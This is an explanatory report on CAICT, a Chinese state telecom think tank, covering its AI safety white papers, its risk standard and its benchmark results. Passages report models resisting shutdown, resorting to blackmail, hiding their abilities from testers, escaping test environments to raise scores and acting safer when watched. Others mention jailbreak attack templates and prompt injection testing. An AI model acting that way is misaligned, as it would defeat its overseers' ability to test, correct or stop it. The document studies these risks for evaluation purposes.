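# CAICT: China's state telecom think tank and its AI safety evaluations

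## What CAICT is and how it stands between the ministry and industry

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT; 中国信息通信研究院, or 中国信通院 for short) is a research institute in Beijing under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It studies telecoms, the digital economy and artificial intelligence. It also publishes white papers, drafts technical standards and tests products, including AI models. CAICT plays the leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a state-guided body whose members include Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

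Foreign readers often encounter CAICT through its statistics. In August 2026 China Daily (2026) reported its estimates that China's AI industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan ($177 billion) in 2025, up 40 percent from the year before, and that the country had more than 6,600 AI companies, 15 percent of the world's total. An MIIT official, Du Guangda, had used the same 1.2 trillion yuan figure in a speech that April, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026), a summary for European readers who follow Chinese standards. The match isn't independent confirmation, since CAICT does research for the ministry and both figures may well come from one calculation.

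CAICT perhaps publishes more research on AI governance than any other government-backed think tank in China, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a yearly review by the social enterprise Concordia AI. CAICT also runs a series of safety tests on AI models, called the AI Safety Benchmark, and publishes the results in dated rounds.

### From the posts ministry to AI

The academy dates from 1957, when it belonged to the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, and for decades its name changed with the ministry's. According to its member profile at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain trade group, it became the Telecommunications Research Institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998, and of MIIT in 2008. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, reports that some people in the industry still used an old English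 name, the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research. Wang Zhiqin, receiving a guest from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (2020), claimed that all new Chinese discoveries in information and communications technology belong to the academy. That cannot be literally true, because Huawei and ZTE also make discoveries in the field.

CAICT describes itself in its *新基建产品手册* (2020), a product manual for local governments and companies, as a 直属科研事业单位 of MIIT (a public institution for scientific research, directly under the ministry). "Public institution" is a Chinese legal category with no exact Western equivalent. The state sets up these bodies to do public work, such as teaching or research, but they are not organs of government and do not make regulations. Concordia AI calls CAICT a "non-state public institution", which conveys that it is not a government organ but somewhat obscures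 that the state set it up.

The central government is covering the full cost of CAICT's new campus in the Tongzhou district of Beijing, according to CAICT's tender notice, *中国信息通信研究院信息通信技术产业创新基地建设项目施工招标资格预审公告*. The tender is for about 286,000 square metres of floor space, at an estimated contract price of 2.45 billion yuan. CAICT's running costs may be funded differently. The China Academy of Industrial Internet, a sister institute under MIIT, budgeted 805 million yuan for 2026 and expected only 4 percent of it from that year's state appropriation and 68 percent from its own services. If CAICT finances itself in a similar way, it depends heavily on customers, presumably including some companies whose products it tests, but its proportions could differ a good deal.

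CAICT's president in 2026 is Yu Xiaohui, who was chief engineer of the institute under its former name, according to *YU Xiaohui*, a biographical note from the International Telecommunication Union. Wei Kai directs its AI research institute, as China Daily reported in July 2025, and his other posts connect CAICT to both the ministry and industry. By April 2026 he was also secretary general of MIIT's committee for AI standards, and he coordinates the industry alliance AIIA as head of its General Group.

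### What the ministry decides and what CAICT does

MIIT regulates telecoms and software, manages electronics manufacturing, plans industrial development and oversees the defence industry, according to the US-China Business Council's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)* (2020). CAICT gives the ministry expert advice on policy, drafts standards and runs technical trials, and its senior people write articles that present the ministry's view of a technology.

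In the trials of 5G mobile networks, the ministry oversaw the work and CAICT served as a key technical certifier, checking whether equipment met performance and other standards. CAICT also helps to write legislation that other bodies enact. DigiChina notes that CAICT experts contributed to China's Cybersecurity Law and sit on working groups of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

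CAICT comes closer to regulation in one role, as one of the outside technical organisations certified to take part in the security reviews of network products that the Cybersecurity Law requires. New America's *Profile* (2018), the same text as DigiChina's, refers in its subtitle to CAICT's "significant regulatory roles". The phrase is fair when applied to testing, because CAICT gains some authority when a regulator relies on its measurements. But the power to make rules or refuse licences belongs to the ministry or another agency.

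MIIT builds up and supervises the industry, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet censor, regulates what the industry offers the public. Under rules from July 2023, anyone who offers a public chatbot or image generator in China must register it with the Cyberspace Administration. The developer tests the model against a bank of questions about politically unacceptable content, discrimination and other risks. Regulators then get access to the model before launch, and both the provincial and national offices must approve it. Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. The registration procedure, as Concordia AI describes it, does not require a test by CAICT.

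The two agencies also compete to some degree. DigiChina read the academy's white papers partly as MIIT's effort to secure a role in new technologies while rival parts of the party-state were setting their own standards. A CAICT paper on AI safety can be sound research and also help the ministry claim a role in the field.

### The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance

AIIA launched on 13 October 2017. *China calls for AI alliance* (Cheng, 2017) reported that more than 240 companies and institutes had joined, that several ministries and commissions backed the alliance, and that leading institutes such as CAICT would run it. Four government bodies back it: the National Development and Reform Commission (the central economic planner), the Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT, and the Cyberspace Administration. Wang, a staff member at both CAICT and AIIA, describes their role as "supervision"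 in the slides *What we do to embrace the Intelligence New Norm*. The mobile operators' trade body GSMA, which signed a cooperation agreement with AIIA in 2025, calls it "guidance".

Sources disagree more seriously about how the alliance relates to CAICT. Some treat AIIA as a branch of CAICT, others as an alliance that answers to the ministry. Formally, it is a separate body. Wang's slides show a general meeting of members, a council, a steering committee, a secretariat and ten working groups, including one for security and another for evaluation. *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites AIIA's own website, which lists CAICT among the founding institutions. Being a founder does not make CAICT the alliance's owner.

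In practice, CAICT manages AIIA, though four government bodies supervise the alliance and its members are mostly companies. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 review by Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), states that CAICT leads the alliance and discusses the two together because so much of their work is joint. Wang's opening slide lists both as the speaker's affiliation, above a CAICT email address. CAICT staff have probably helped produce any announcement that comes from AIIA.

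Luong and Arnold looked up all 567 organisations on the alliance's March 2020 membership list. Of these, 511 were companies, 31 were academic institutions and 21 were government entities, which fits the alliance's description of itself as market-driven. But state-owned enterprises and government members together held nearly half of the 28 vice-chair seats in the top tier, compared with 19 percent of the next tier and 9 percent of ordinary members. They concluded that the alliance's activities probably follow the central government's priorities when these differ from what companies want.

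They also found that iDeepWise, which won a 2018 AIIA competition in medical AI, received a cash prize of 500,000 yuan, research subsidies of 6 million yuan over three years and 20 million yuan in investment from a state-backed fund. Sums of that size give a start-up a reason to stay on good terms with the AIIA.

The seat count is more than six years old, and the alliance has grown since. By February 2026 AIIA had 1,439 members and 45 working groups, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). The balance in the top tier may have shifted, but the alliance's ties to the ministry have not obviously weakened, since a former MIIT vice minister, Wang Jiangping, chairs its Strategic Committee.

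Like AIIA, an MIIT "key laboratory" for evaluating AI technology shares CAICT's work. The laboratory is part of CAICT and is named on many of the tests. One expert told Elmgren and Guest that it handles technical implementation under CAICT's management. All the laboratory's work that they found prominently mentioned CAICT, so they treated the two as one.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In English, AI safety usually means preventing harm from a system that works badly or escapes control, and AI security means protecting systems and data from attackers. "Security" can also mean national security, as it often does in Chinese politics. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites the China scholar Matt Sheehan, who found that Communist Party calls for AI to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable have historically been much more about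 national security and sovereign control over the technology than about how the systems behave.

A report that CAICT published in 2025 covers both AI safety and AI security. The newsletter ChinAI, which translates Chinese writing on AI, translates the title as *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The report includes results on hallucination, the false content that models present as fact, which belongs under safety. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it also gives figures on how much more harmful content a model produces when users try to trick it, which is closer to security.

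The translator's choice can therefore make CAICT look more or less like a Western AI safety organisation than it is. In July 2024 a major party meeting called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI, and the official English version used "safety" where some earlier documents had used "security". It is safer to judge a document by the risks it covers than by which of the two words is in its title.

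### Why a foreign review picked CAICT

In late 2023 the United States and Britain each set up an AI safety institute, a government-backed technical body that studies the safety of the most advanced AI. The institutes' main job is safety evaluation, which means testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities or a tendency to use them. They also help to set standards, and they cooperate with companies and with each other. Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed. When an international network of these institutes first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, China had no institute to send. Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* discussed this gap that week.

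In their longer review for IAPS, they looked for existing Chinese bodies that did comparable work. They collected names from English-language reporting on Chinese AI governance and searched Google and Sogou in Chinese, pairing "AI safety" with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. They then repeated the search within Chinese government websites. To qualify, an institution had to perform at least one of the three functions of the American and British institutes (technical research, standards, cooperation). If this work was a sideline, they required more than one sign of it. The institution also had to belong to the government or have close links with it, which excluded most university groups and company laboratories, however good their research.

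The review identified five bodies as the most promising and matched each to the topics on which foreigners might usefully approach it. CAICT had done work under all three functions, but the review recommended it only for evaluations. Other bodies were stronger candidates for the other two functions. TC260 had written the more important safety standards, while a Tsinghua University institute and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had organised international conferences and dialogues.

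CAICT had the longer record in testing, having evaluated AI systems as an outside party since 2018. By March 2024 it had tested more than 60 large models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-up Zhipu. Its safety questions covered familiar topics such as bias and violent content, but also what the review translates as "anti-human inclinations", which may reflect concern about losing control of AI. A 2023 CAICT paper had explicitly named loss of control as a danger. Through AIIA, the academy also had a channel to nearly every important company.

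The recommendation is weaker evidence than it may sound, because Elmgren and Guest measured overlap in activity from public documents and did not check whether CAICT's tests were any good. Much of the testing they counted had little to do with danger. The "trustworthy AI" evaluations of 2021 mainly rated how useful and mature a product was, for instance how well it translated. Several experts told them that companies take part largely because a good score helps sell the product. Elmgren and Guest also warned that naming an institution as promising was not a blanket approval of working with it.

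The review's five picks were a good guess about whom Beijing would choose. In February 2025 a network of Chinese institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared as the country's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, and a later note on IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes it as the official one. The member list in DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* includes CAICT, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua, which are all of the review's picks except TC260.

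## White papers and standards: what CAICT says safe AI requires

CAICT's white papers and standards show what the academy wants companies to do. They are not evidence of how any model behaves or whether companies follow the advice.

### The trustworthy AI white paper of 2021

CAICT first set out its requirements at length in July 2021, in the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, written with JD Explore Academy, a research laboratory of the online retailer JD. The preface quotes Xi Jinping, who in October 2018 called on the Politburo to ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable.

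The white paper lists five properties of a trustworthy AI system: it is reliable and controllable, it is transparent and explainable, it protects data, it makes clear who is responsible for what, and it is diverse and inclusive. The list almost exactly matches one that the consulting firm Deloitte had published the year before, as Matt Sheehan pointed out in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021). Sheehan took the resemblance as a sign that Chinese policy advisers follow foreign debates closely.

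CAICT and JD wanted to turn these principles into engineering practice. They recommended federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can work out one person's data from the result. They also wanted more legislation, commercial insurance for AI, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do).

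A white paper cannot bind companies, so the duties it set out for them were suggestions. Testing was the exception because CAICT could act on it directly. It had opened its "trustworthy AI" evaluations to companies in April 2021, three months before the paper appeared. The paper described testing as a key part of trustworthy AI, which may well be right, but CAICT was recommending a service it already offered.

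### What CAICT added for large models

CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022), published some months before ChatGPT came out, covered governance alongside technical breakthroughs and practical uses. In July 2023, CAICT released another paper on trusted AI with Tsinghua University and the financial technology company Ant Group at a Shanghai forum on large models, according to the technology site BestHub.

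CAICT made the larger change in December 2024, when it published its *AI Risk Governance Report*. The report kept the five properties as guiding principles and added a procedure that companies could follow. It also divided AI risks into two classes. Inherent risks (内生) are faults in the system itself, such as poisoned training data, software vulnerabilities or a model that attackers can manipulate. Derived risks (衍生) arise when people use the system, and range from leaked secrets and fraud to lost jobs and social unrest. CAICT's example of fraud was a HK$200 million deepfake scam in Hong Kong. This class also includes the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but the report gave that only two sentences, one of them about OpenAI's admission that its o1 model had raised the risk.

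Under the procedure, the company first identifies the risks. It then estimates how much damage each could do and how likely it is, and compares the severity with what it is prepared to accept. A risk far above the acceptable level gets high priority, one at about that level medium, and one far below it low. If the company can't soon reduce a high-priority risk, it should postpone or cancel the launch. It can accept and monitor a small risk, or insure against one that would cost money but do little harm to society. After taking these measures, it checks whether the remaining risk is low enough for the system to go into use.

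CAICT named laws, industry standards and social ethics as influences on the acceptable level, but left each organisation to adjust it. Two companies with the same faulty chatbot could therefore both follow the procedure properly, even if one launched it and the other waited.

CAICT argued that industry needs a larger role because legislation lags behind the technology, AI products cross borders, and many firms contribute to a single product. These are good reasons for companies to act before the law does, but much weaker reasons for letting a company decide how much risk other people should bear, since any delay costs the company money.

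### The AI safety governance report

CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Research Report (2025)* has a cover date of January 2026. It is separate from CAICT's November 2025 report, which ChinAI also translated and which recaps some of the academy's model tests. According to ChinAI, four people from CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security wrote a slide version of the governance report.

CAICT mainly argues that companies can't secure AI the way they secure ordinary software, by patching one hole after another. Anyone who can write a sentence can attack a chatbot. Tests are hard to repeat because so much depends on the setting in which people use the model. And nobody knows in advance everything a new model can do.

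The report keeps the 2024 categories of inherent and derived risks and updates the examples. One example is Ollama, a program for running AI models on a user's own machines. By default, it left a network port open without checking who connected, so outsiders could reach DeepSeek models that organisations had installed privately. CAICT also worries that open-source models make misuse easier. The slides cite KawaiiGPT, a black-market tool that a user could set up in under five minutes. KawaiiGPT is a poor example of a serious danger, since an analysis quoted by ChinAI found such tools technically underwhelming.

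CAICT also describes two kinds of problem that are less technical. In large companies, one business department is usually responsible for AI safety but struggles to coordinate the engineers, lawyers and IT staff it needs. Cooperation between companies is also weak. Test results from different institutions are hard to compare, firms have nowhere to share what they learn from incidents, and labels on AI-generated content often disappear when the content moves to another platform.

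The recommendations form a grid that CAICT calls "two horizontals, three verticals" (两横三纵). Management and technology are the horizontals, and development, deployment and use are the verticals. On the management side, a company should write down its rules, set up an expert team and audit itself regularly. The technical advice depends on the stage:

- **Development:** screen the sources of training data, train the model to recognise unsafe requests, and have a "red team" attack it before release.
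- **Deployment:** scan the underlying software for holes and install filters that catch forbidden words, hidden bad intent and risky actions by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves).
- **Use:** limit what each user can reach, mark AI-generated content, and watch for signs such as very long sessions that a user is becoming emotionally dependent.

Most of this is sensible and fairly ordinary security practice. The evidence that it works is thin, because CAICT mostly supports the advice with companies' descriptions of their own measures. Tencent, Alibaba, China Mobile, China Unicom and the Postal Savings Bank of China helped with the report and also appear in it as examples of good practice. For example, CAICT says the bank's two-way filter sharply reduced the risk of improper answers, but gives no figure.

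CAICT treats loss of control seriously but briefly. In the main passage, it cites an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, resorted to blackmail 84 percent of the time. Every model that CAICT names there is American. For remedies, CAICT points to foreign research that tries to expose deception by misleading the model about whether it is in a test, setting traps disguised as routine tasks, and monitoring its written reasoning. On the report's last page, CAICT warns that a future AI might surpass human intelligence and no longer share basic human interests.

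The report gives even less space to catastrophic misuse. CAICT notes in passing that the probability that someone will use AI for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate. It tells developers to decide how much frontier risk they will accept and cites OpenAI's safety framework as a model, but it doesn't propose a level of dangerous ability at which they should stop. The 44-page report discusses false content, data protection and deepfakes throughout, and devotes about seven pages to finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecoms.

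That balance suits a hospital or bank, for which a wrong answer or a leak is a bigger risk today than a model that resists shutdown. It is much less useful to the few Chinese companies that build the most capable models.

### The risk management standard, YD/T 7173-2026

CAICT mentioned in the governance report that it was leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk. MIIT approved the standard, YD/T 7173-2026, in July 2026, and it took effect on 1 November. CAICT drafted it with 22 universities, research institutes and technology companies, according to *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, an article in the business outlet Yicai (Song, 2026). The standard applies to organisations that develop or use AI, and covers how they organise themselves, run their procedures and protect their systems.

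The standard includes a checklist that groups possible sources of risk by type and matches them with the abilities a company needs to control them. Staff work through the checklist, analyse each risk they find and grade it by impact as severe, high, medium or low. They record the results in an assessment report and their measures in a response report. The standard calls an unacceptable risk a "hidden danger" (隐患), a term also used in Chinese workplace safety rules, and classifies hidden dangers as major, moderate or general.

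The standard also requires AI systems to be able to control risk in eight respects. Seven of them correspond closely to the properties in the 2021 white paper:

| White paper, 2021 | Standard, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | Reliability; controllability |
| Transparent and explainable | Transparency; explainability |
| Data protection | Privacy protection |
| Clear responsibility | Accountability |
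| Diversity and inclusiveness | Fairness |
| No separate property | Safety or security (*anquan*) |

CAICT's idea of a good system has changed little since before ChatGPT, but its demands have become more specific. For reliability, a system needs a "value alignment" mechanism, a way to keep its output in line with intended goals and ethical norms. For transparency, its output must carry visible and hidden labels or watermarks. For accountability, an independent audit must verify how the system runs and what it produces, and there must be a channel for outside oversight.

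For example, a bank that connects a customer service chatbot to its records might discover that a cleverly worded request makes the chatbot reveal other customers' account data. The bank's staff would find a related source of risk, processing personal information without consent, in the checklist's section on the safety of application services. They would then analyse how a leak would affect the bank and its customers.

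According to Song, a small financial loss or some damage to an organisation's reputation counts as low risk. A leak of critical data, a halt to key business, serious damage to property or a complete loss of reputation counts as severe. If the account data are critical, the risk is severe even if the bank would lose little money. The bank could hardly call such a leak acceptable, so it would also record a hidden danger, presumably a major one.

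The bank might respond by letting the chatbot open only the logged-in customer's records. The governance report describes a CAICT question-answering system that similarly answers strictly according to each user's permissions. After making this change, the bank would repeat the attack and keep the chatbot offline if the leak persisted.

The grade depends heavily on whether the records count as "critical". A bank could get a lower grade by classing the same records as ordinary business data, and would have an obvious motive to do so. The published examples of low and severe risk also concern harm to organisations. If the rest of the scale does too, it will be of little use for judging a model that might help someone make a weapon.

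The "T" in YD/T marks a recommended standard, so companies don't have to comply unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Song mentions no penalty for ignoring the standard and no body that inspects companies, and the article does not explain who would carry out the independent audits. CAICT plans to try out the standard in fields such as finance and medicine. It already tests AI products, so it could easily offer assessments against the standard, and a certificate might then matter to customers even without legal force. The standard is five weeks old, and it is too early to tell whether it has changed what companies do.

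The standard is part of a wider MIIT programme. In July 2025, the ministry's AI standards committee issued a guide to the whole system of AI safety standards it wants for industry and information technology.

### The Cyberspace Administration's alternative

A rival document gives much more weight to loss of control. The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and with two research bodies from the regulator's field. The previous year's version already showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). The new version makes keeping AI under human control one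 of its five basic principles, and its preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement. It also describes models that hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 grades risk by where a system is used, how widely it is used, and how intelligent it is. A very capable model could therefore be rated dangerous before it had caused any organisation a financial loss, which is harder on a scale based on business losses, like the one in CAICT's standard.

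## The model tests: methods, results and limits

CAICT's tests give some evidence of how Chinese models behave, which its white papers and standards do not. This evidence covers only the questions CAICT asks, and CAICT usually does not say which model gave which answers.

### How a test round works

CAICT built the AI Safety Benchmark with more than 30 companies, research institutes and universities, according to its January 2026 report on the AI industry. The questions cover "bottom lines and red lines" (roughly, content that a model must never produce), social ethics and data security. By January 2026 the benchmark had more than a million test items and over 80 attack templates. Each template is a reusable way to disguise a request, so testers can check whether a model that refuses a plainly harmful question will answer a disguised version.

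In a typical quarterly round, CAICT takes one topic, puts questions to a group of models and counts the bad answers. The criteria for a bad answer depend on the topic. For hallucination, CAICT advises testers in its governance report to check facts against authoritative sources or a bank of standard answers, and to check whether the answer fits what the user asked and said earlier. A chatbot that gets the date of a treaty wrong fails on facts. If it adds a clause of its own when summarising a contract, it is unfaithful to the user's material, even if such clauses are common. CAICT presumably scores its own rounds in a similar way.

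Someone still has to decide whether each answer passes. CAICT says in the industry report that expert graders are expensive and AI graders still show bias. It was writing about tests of general ability, but judging whether an answer is harmful or too flattering is surely no easier. CAICT could also change its method between rounds, because an industry standard for safety benchmarks was still only a proposal in January 2026.

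CAICT brings companies in with AIIA's help, so some of the firms that helped to build the benchmark may also have models in it.

### The assessments that end in certificates

CAICT also tests products that companies submit. In early 2026 it invited companies to register for the year's first batch, according to the newsletter ChinAI. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publish results. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, presents these assessments as part of the AI Safety Benchmark.

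They share a tester and a name, but it is more useful to think of them as two schemes. In a quarterly round, CAICT compares many models and publishes mostly anonymous totals. In a registered assessment, a company puts forward a product and hopes to leave with a certificate. The product need not be a model at all, as some examples from the five categories of 2026 show:

| Category | Example of an assessment |
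|---|---|
| Safety of the AI itself | Safety of coding models |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models |
| AI applications | Safety of AI smartphones |
| AI that serves safety and security | AI agents that automate security work |
| AI infrastructure | "AI coding autonomy rate" |

Coding models turn up in both schemes, which makes the two easy to confuse.

A company that expects a poor result can choose not to register, so the certified products are probably safer than average, and they are a bad guide to how safe Chinese AI is in general. The quarterly rounds are a better guide.

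### The first rounds, 2024 to early 2025

CAICT released its first results on 10 April 2024, under a title that called the benchmark "authoritative". Ding (2024), in *ChinAI #261*, described authority as CAICT's goal, which seems fairer for a first attempt.

That round covered a wide range of topics, including what ChinAI translates as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". Questions like these mostly test a chatbot's answers. A model that gives reassuring answers about power can still behave badly once it has tools and a goal, so a good score would be weak evidence about loss of control.

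For the fourth quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. DeepSeek-VL-Chat was one of the nine. CAICT used several attack methods, including prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the material a model reads. It did not attribute the scores to companies.

CAICT later reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful output at three times its usual rate, a 200 percent increase, when testers tried to make it misbehave. An increase from 20 percent to 60 would be alarming, but one from 0.5 percent to 1.5 would be much less so. Without the starting rate or the model's name, the figure mainly shows that the model's safeguards weakened under attack.

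CAICT's test round for the first quarter of 2025, published on 8 May, covered only hallucination. In its January 2026 governance report, CAICT wrote that its test data showed hallucination rates above 10 percent for language models and above 30 percent for multimodal ones. These figures may come from that round or a later one. The rates depend on how hard the test questions are, so they don't show how often chatbots give users false information in everyday use. The gap between the two kinds of model is more informative, provided that CAICT gave them questions of similar difficulty. It gives a company that wants a model to read scanned forms or X-rays reason to check the output more closely than it would for text.

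### Coding models and DeepSeek R1

In July 2025 CAICT published results for models that write code. An attacker may try to get such a model to produce malicious code, and a model can also leave security holes in code it writes for an honest programmer.

CAICT made its test set for coding models from pieces of real open-source projects. It turned them into risky tasks and added attacks to produce malicious instructions. The set has more than 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages, 14 kinds of programming work and 13 attack methods. Using real code is a strength, since a model that handles textbook exercises safely may do worse on the messy programs people maintain.

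CAICT tested 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. According to ChinAI, it rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

Only four models in total did better than medium, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high. Either DeepSeek or Zhipu could have had all its models in the two best grades. This difference arises because Alibaba had more models in the test, and it doesn't show that Alibaba did worse than the others.

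CAICT did name the model it tested jointly with Ant Group, the full-size version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. In 6 percent of cases, the working touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk".

A filter that checks only the final answer will miss harmful material in the model's reasoning, which users can often read. But the 6 percent figure is hard to interpret. A model that works out why it should refuse a dangerous request has to mention the danger, and a tester might count that as sensitive. In China, "sensitive" also covers political topics, so some of the 6 percent may have had little to do with physical harm. The rate would also be higher if the testers had chosen provocative questions.

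The CAICT report on this test also includes a finding by Peking University researchers, who got R1 stuck in reasoning that it could not finish. Both a harmless question about a data structure and random characters had this effect. This is a fault of reliability more than content, and it could be expensive for anyone who pays for the computing.

### Sycophancy in 2026

The latest round, for the third quarter of 2026, tested models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For instance, a model might abandon a correct answer because the user insists it is wrong. CAICT checked whether models kept to the facts, their own judgement and proper principles. The sycophancy rate is the share of test cases in which a model gave way.

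CAICT tested 26 models and found an average rate of 9.4 percent and a highest rate of 25.5 percent, according to 钛媒体's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026), a notice on a Chinese technology news site. It also gave the number of models above or below certain rates, from which one can work out the whole distribution:

| Sycophancy rate | Models |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 11 |
| 5% to 10% | 1 |
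| 10% to 15% | 8 |
| 15% or more | 6 |

The 9.4 percent average describes these models poorly, because only one of the 26 scored between 5 and 10 percent. Eleven scored below 5 percent and 14 scored above 10 percent, so the median model was worse than the average. If 9.4 percent is a simple average, the 14 must have averaged roughly 13 to 17 percent, at least two and a half times the average for the 11 best.

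A company choosing a chatbot for a medical helpline would therefore want to know which group its candidate belongs to, but the published summary doesn't name the models. It also doesn't separate the kinds of giving way. Two models with the same rate could differ greatly in how dangerous they are, because praising a mediocre poem is a nuisance, while agreeing with a patient's plan to stop taking insulin could kill someone.

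The result does support the more modest conclusion that current models need not be frequently sycophantic. Eleven models, some possibly from the same developer, kept the rate below 5 percent on the same test that others failed far more often.

### What the scores can support

In 2025 Ding revisited three Chinese safety benchmarks to see whether they were still being maintained. SuperCLUE-Safety, from a group that ranks Chinese models, had last added a batch of models in January 2024. Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, which developed Flames, had last updated its code page in December 2023. CAICT was still publishing every quarter, and ChinAI called its benchmark "the clear standout in terms of regular updates".

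Ding complained that the scope of the tests seemed to be shrinking, from a broad set of topics in April 2024 to hallucination alone a year later. In 2026 he withdrew the complaint, writing in ChinAI that he had missed the detailed work on coding models. He was right to do so, since the series hasn't narrowed to one subject. But part of his concern still holds, because the later rounds that ChinAI and 钛媒体 reported covered attacks, hallucination, code and sycophancy but did not return to power-seeking or hostility to humanity. CAICT has broadened its tests mostly towards problems that customers already have.

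The changes of topic also make it hard to track progress. The 9.4 percent rate for sycophancy isn't comparable with the "above 10 percent" rate for hallucination. To find out whether Chinese models hallucinate less than they did in early 2025, CAICT would have to repeat the hallucination round with comparable questions and publish both results. For the sycophancy round, CAICT also referred to MIIT's 2026 framework for evaluating AI safety, which may make future rounds more consistent.

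Models may also detect that they are being tested. CAICT cites research in its governance report in which strong reasoning models behaved more safely during evaluation and returned to their usual behaviour afterwards. If that happened in CAICT's own rounds, the real rates are worse than the published ones.

Anonymity limits the usefulness of the results more than any other problem. CAICT describes the benchmark in its industry report but doesn't explain why the results are anonymous. The most likely explanation is that companies would be less willing to cooperate if CAICT published bad scores under their names, and CAICT needs their cooperation for its standards and paid services as well as its tests. It may also just be habit. In the same report, CAICT lists 11 cloud platforms whose DeepSeek service it monitored for speed and reliability, but publishes only their average performance.

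CAICT mentions, in connection with tests of ability, that companies cheat on public leaderboards, and it might give this as a reason for hiding the names. Cheating is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but CAICT could still publish the names, since a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen.

### How other bodies test

The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does name the models it tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares one model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, with rivals such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, plus or minus 0.9 points, against 38.1 for Opus 4.8 and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it did not refuse in any of ten tasks where CAISI had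 it develop attacks step by step as an agent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

Readers can challenge these results because CAISI explains how it got them. It downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that the set-up worked. It also describes each test, and states, for example, that its set of malicious hacking requests contains only 30 items. Several of its tests are private, which shows that an evaluator can keep its questions secret and still publish results for named models.

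CAISI's comparison is open to criticism. It tested the American models' safeguards with the extra filters that their companies provide to the public, whereas the downloaded GLM-5.2 presumably lacked any filters that Z.ai runs on its own service. CAISI warns that tests of that service might give different results. It is also a US agency assessing a Chinese competitor, and it risks little by publishing a Chinese company's weaknesses. CAICT would embarrass companies it works with every day if it did the same. But many Chinese models are free to download, and CAICT could test those without anyone's permission.

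Named scores would be especially valuable in China because developers there rarely publish safety results for specific models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reported that, by one count, they had done so for only 31 of 857 releases.

Shanghai AI Lab, another state-backed institution, has gone further than CAICT on the most serious dangers. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models and an analysis of Chinese and foreign ones. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, earlier Chinese work had paid little attention to risks such as strategic deception or help with biological and chemical weapons. The lab used Inspect, the British AI safety institute's evaluation software, and both its methods and its choice of risks were closer to American and British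 practice. This work is more relevant than a sycophancy score to someone worried about catastrophe, though a bank choosing a chatbot would probably find the sycophancy score more useful.

CAICT also has a competitor inside its own ministry's system. In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which MIIT leads, began building its own safety benchmark and invited companies and experts to help. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the benchmark would cover 31 risks under five headings and assess models on six qualities, including fairness, privacy and robustness. The centre plans to combine automated stress tests with human oversight.

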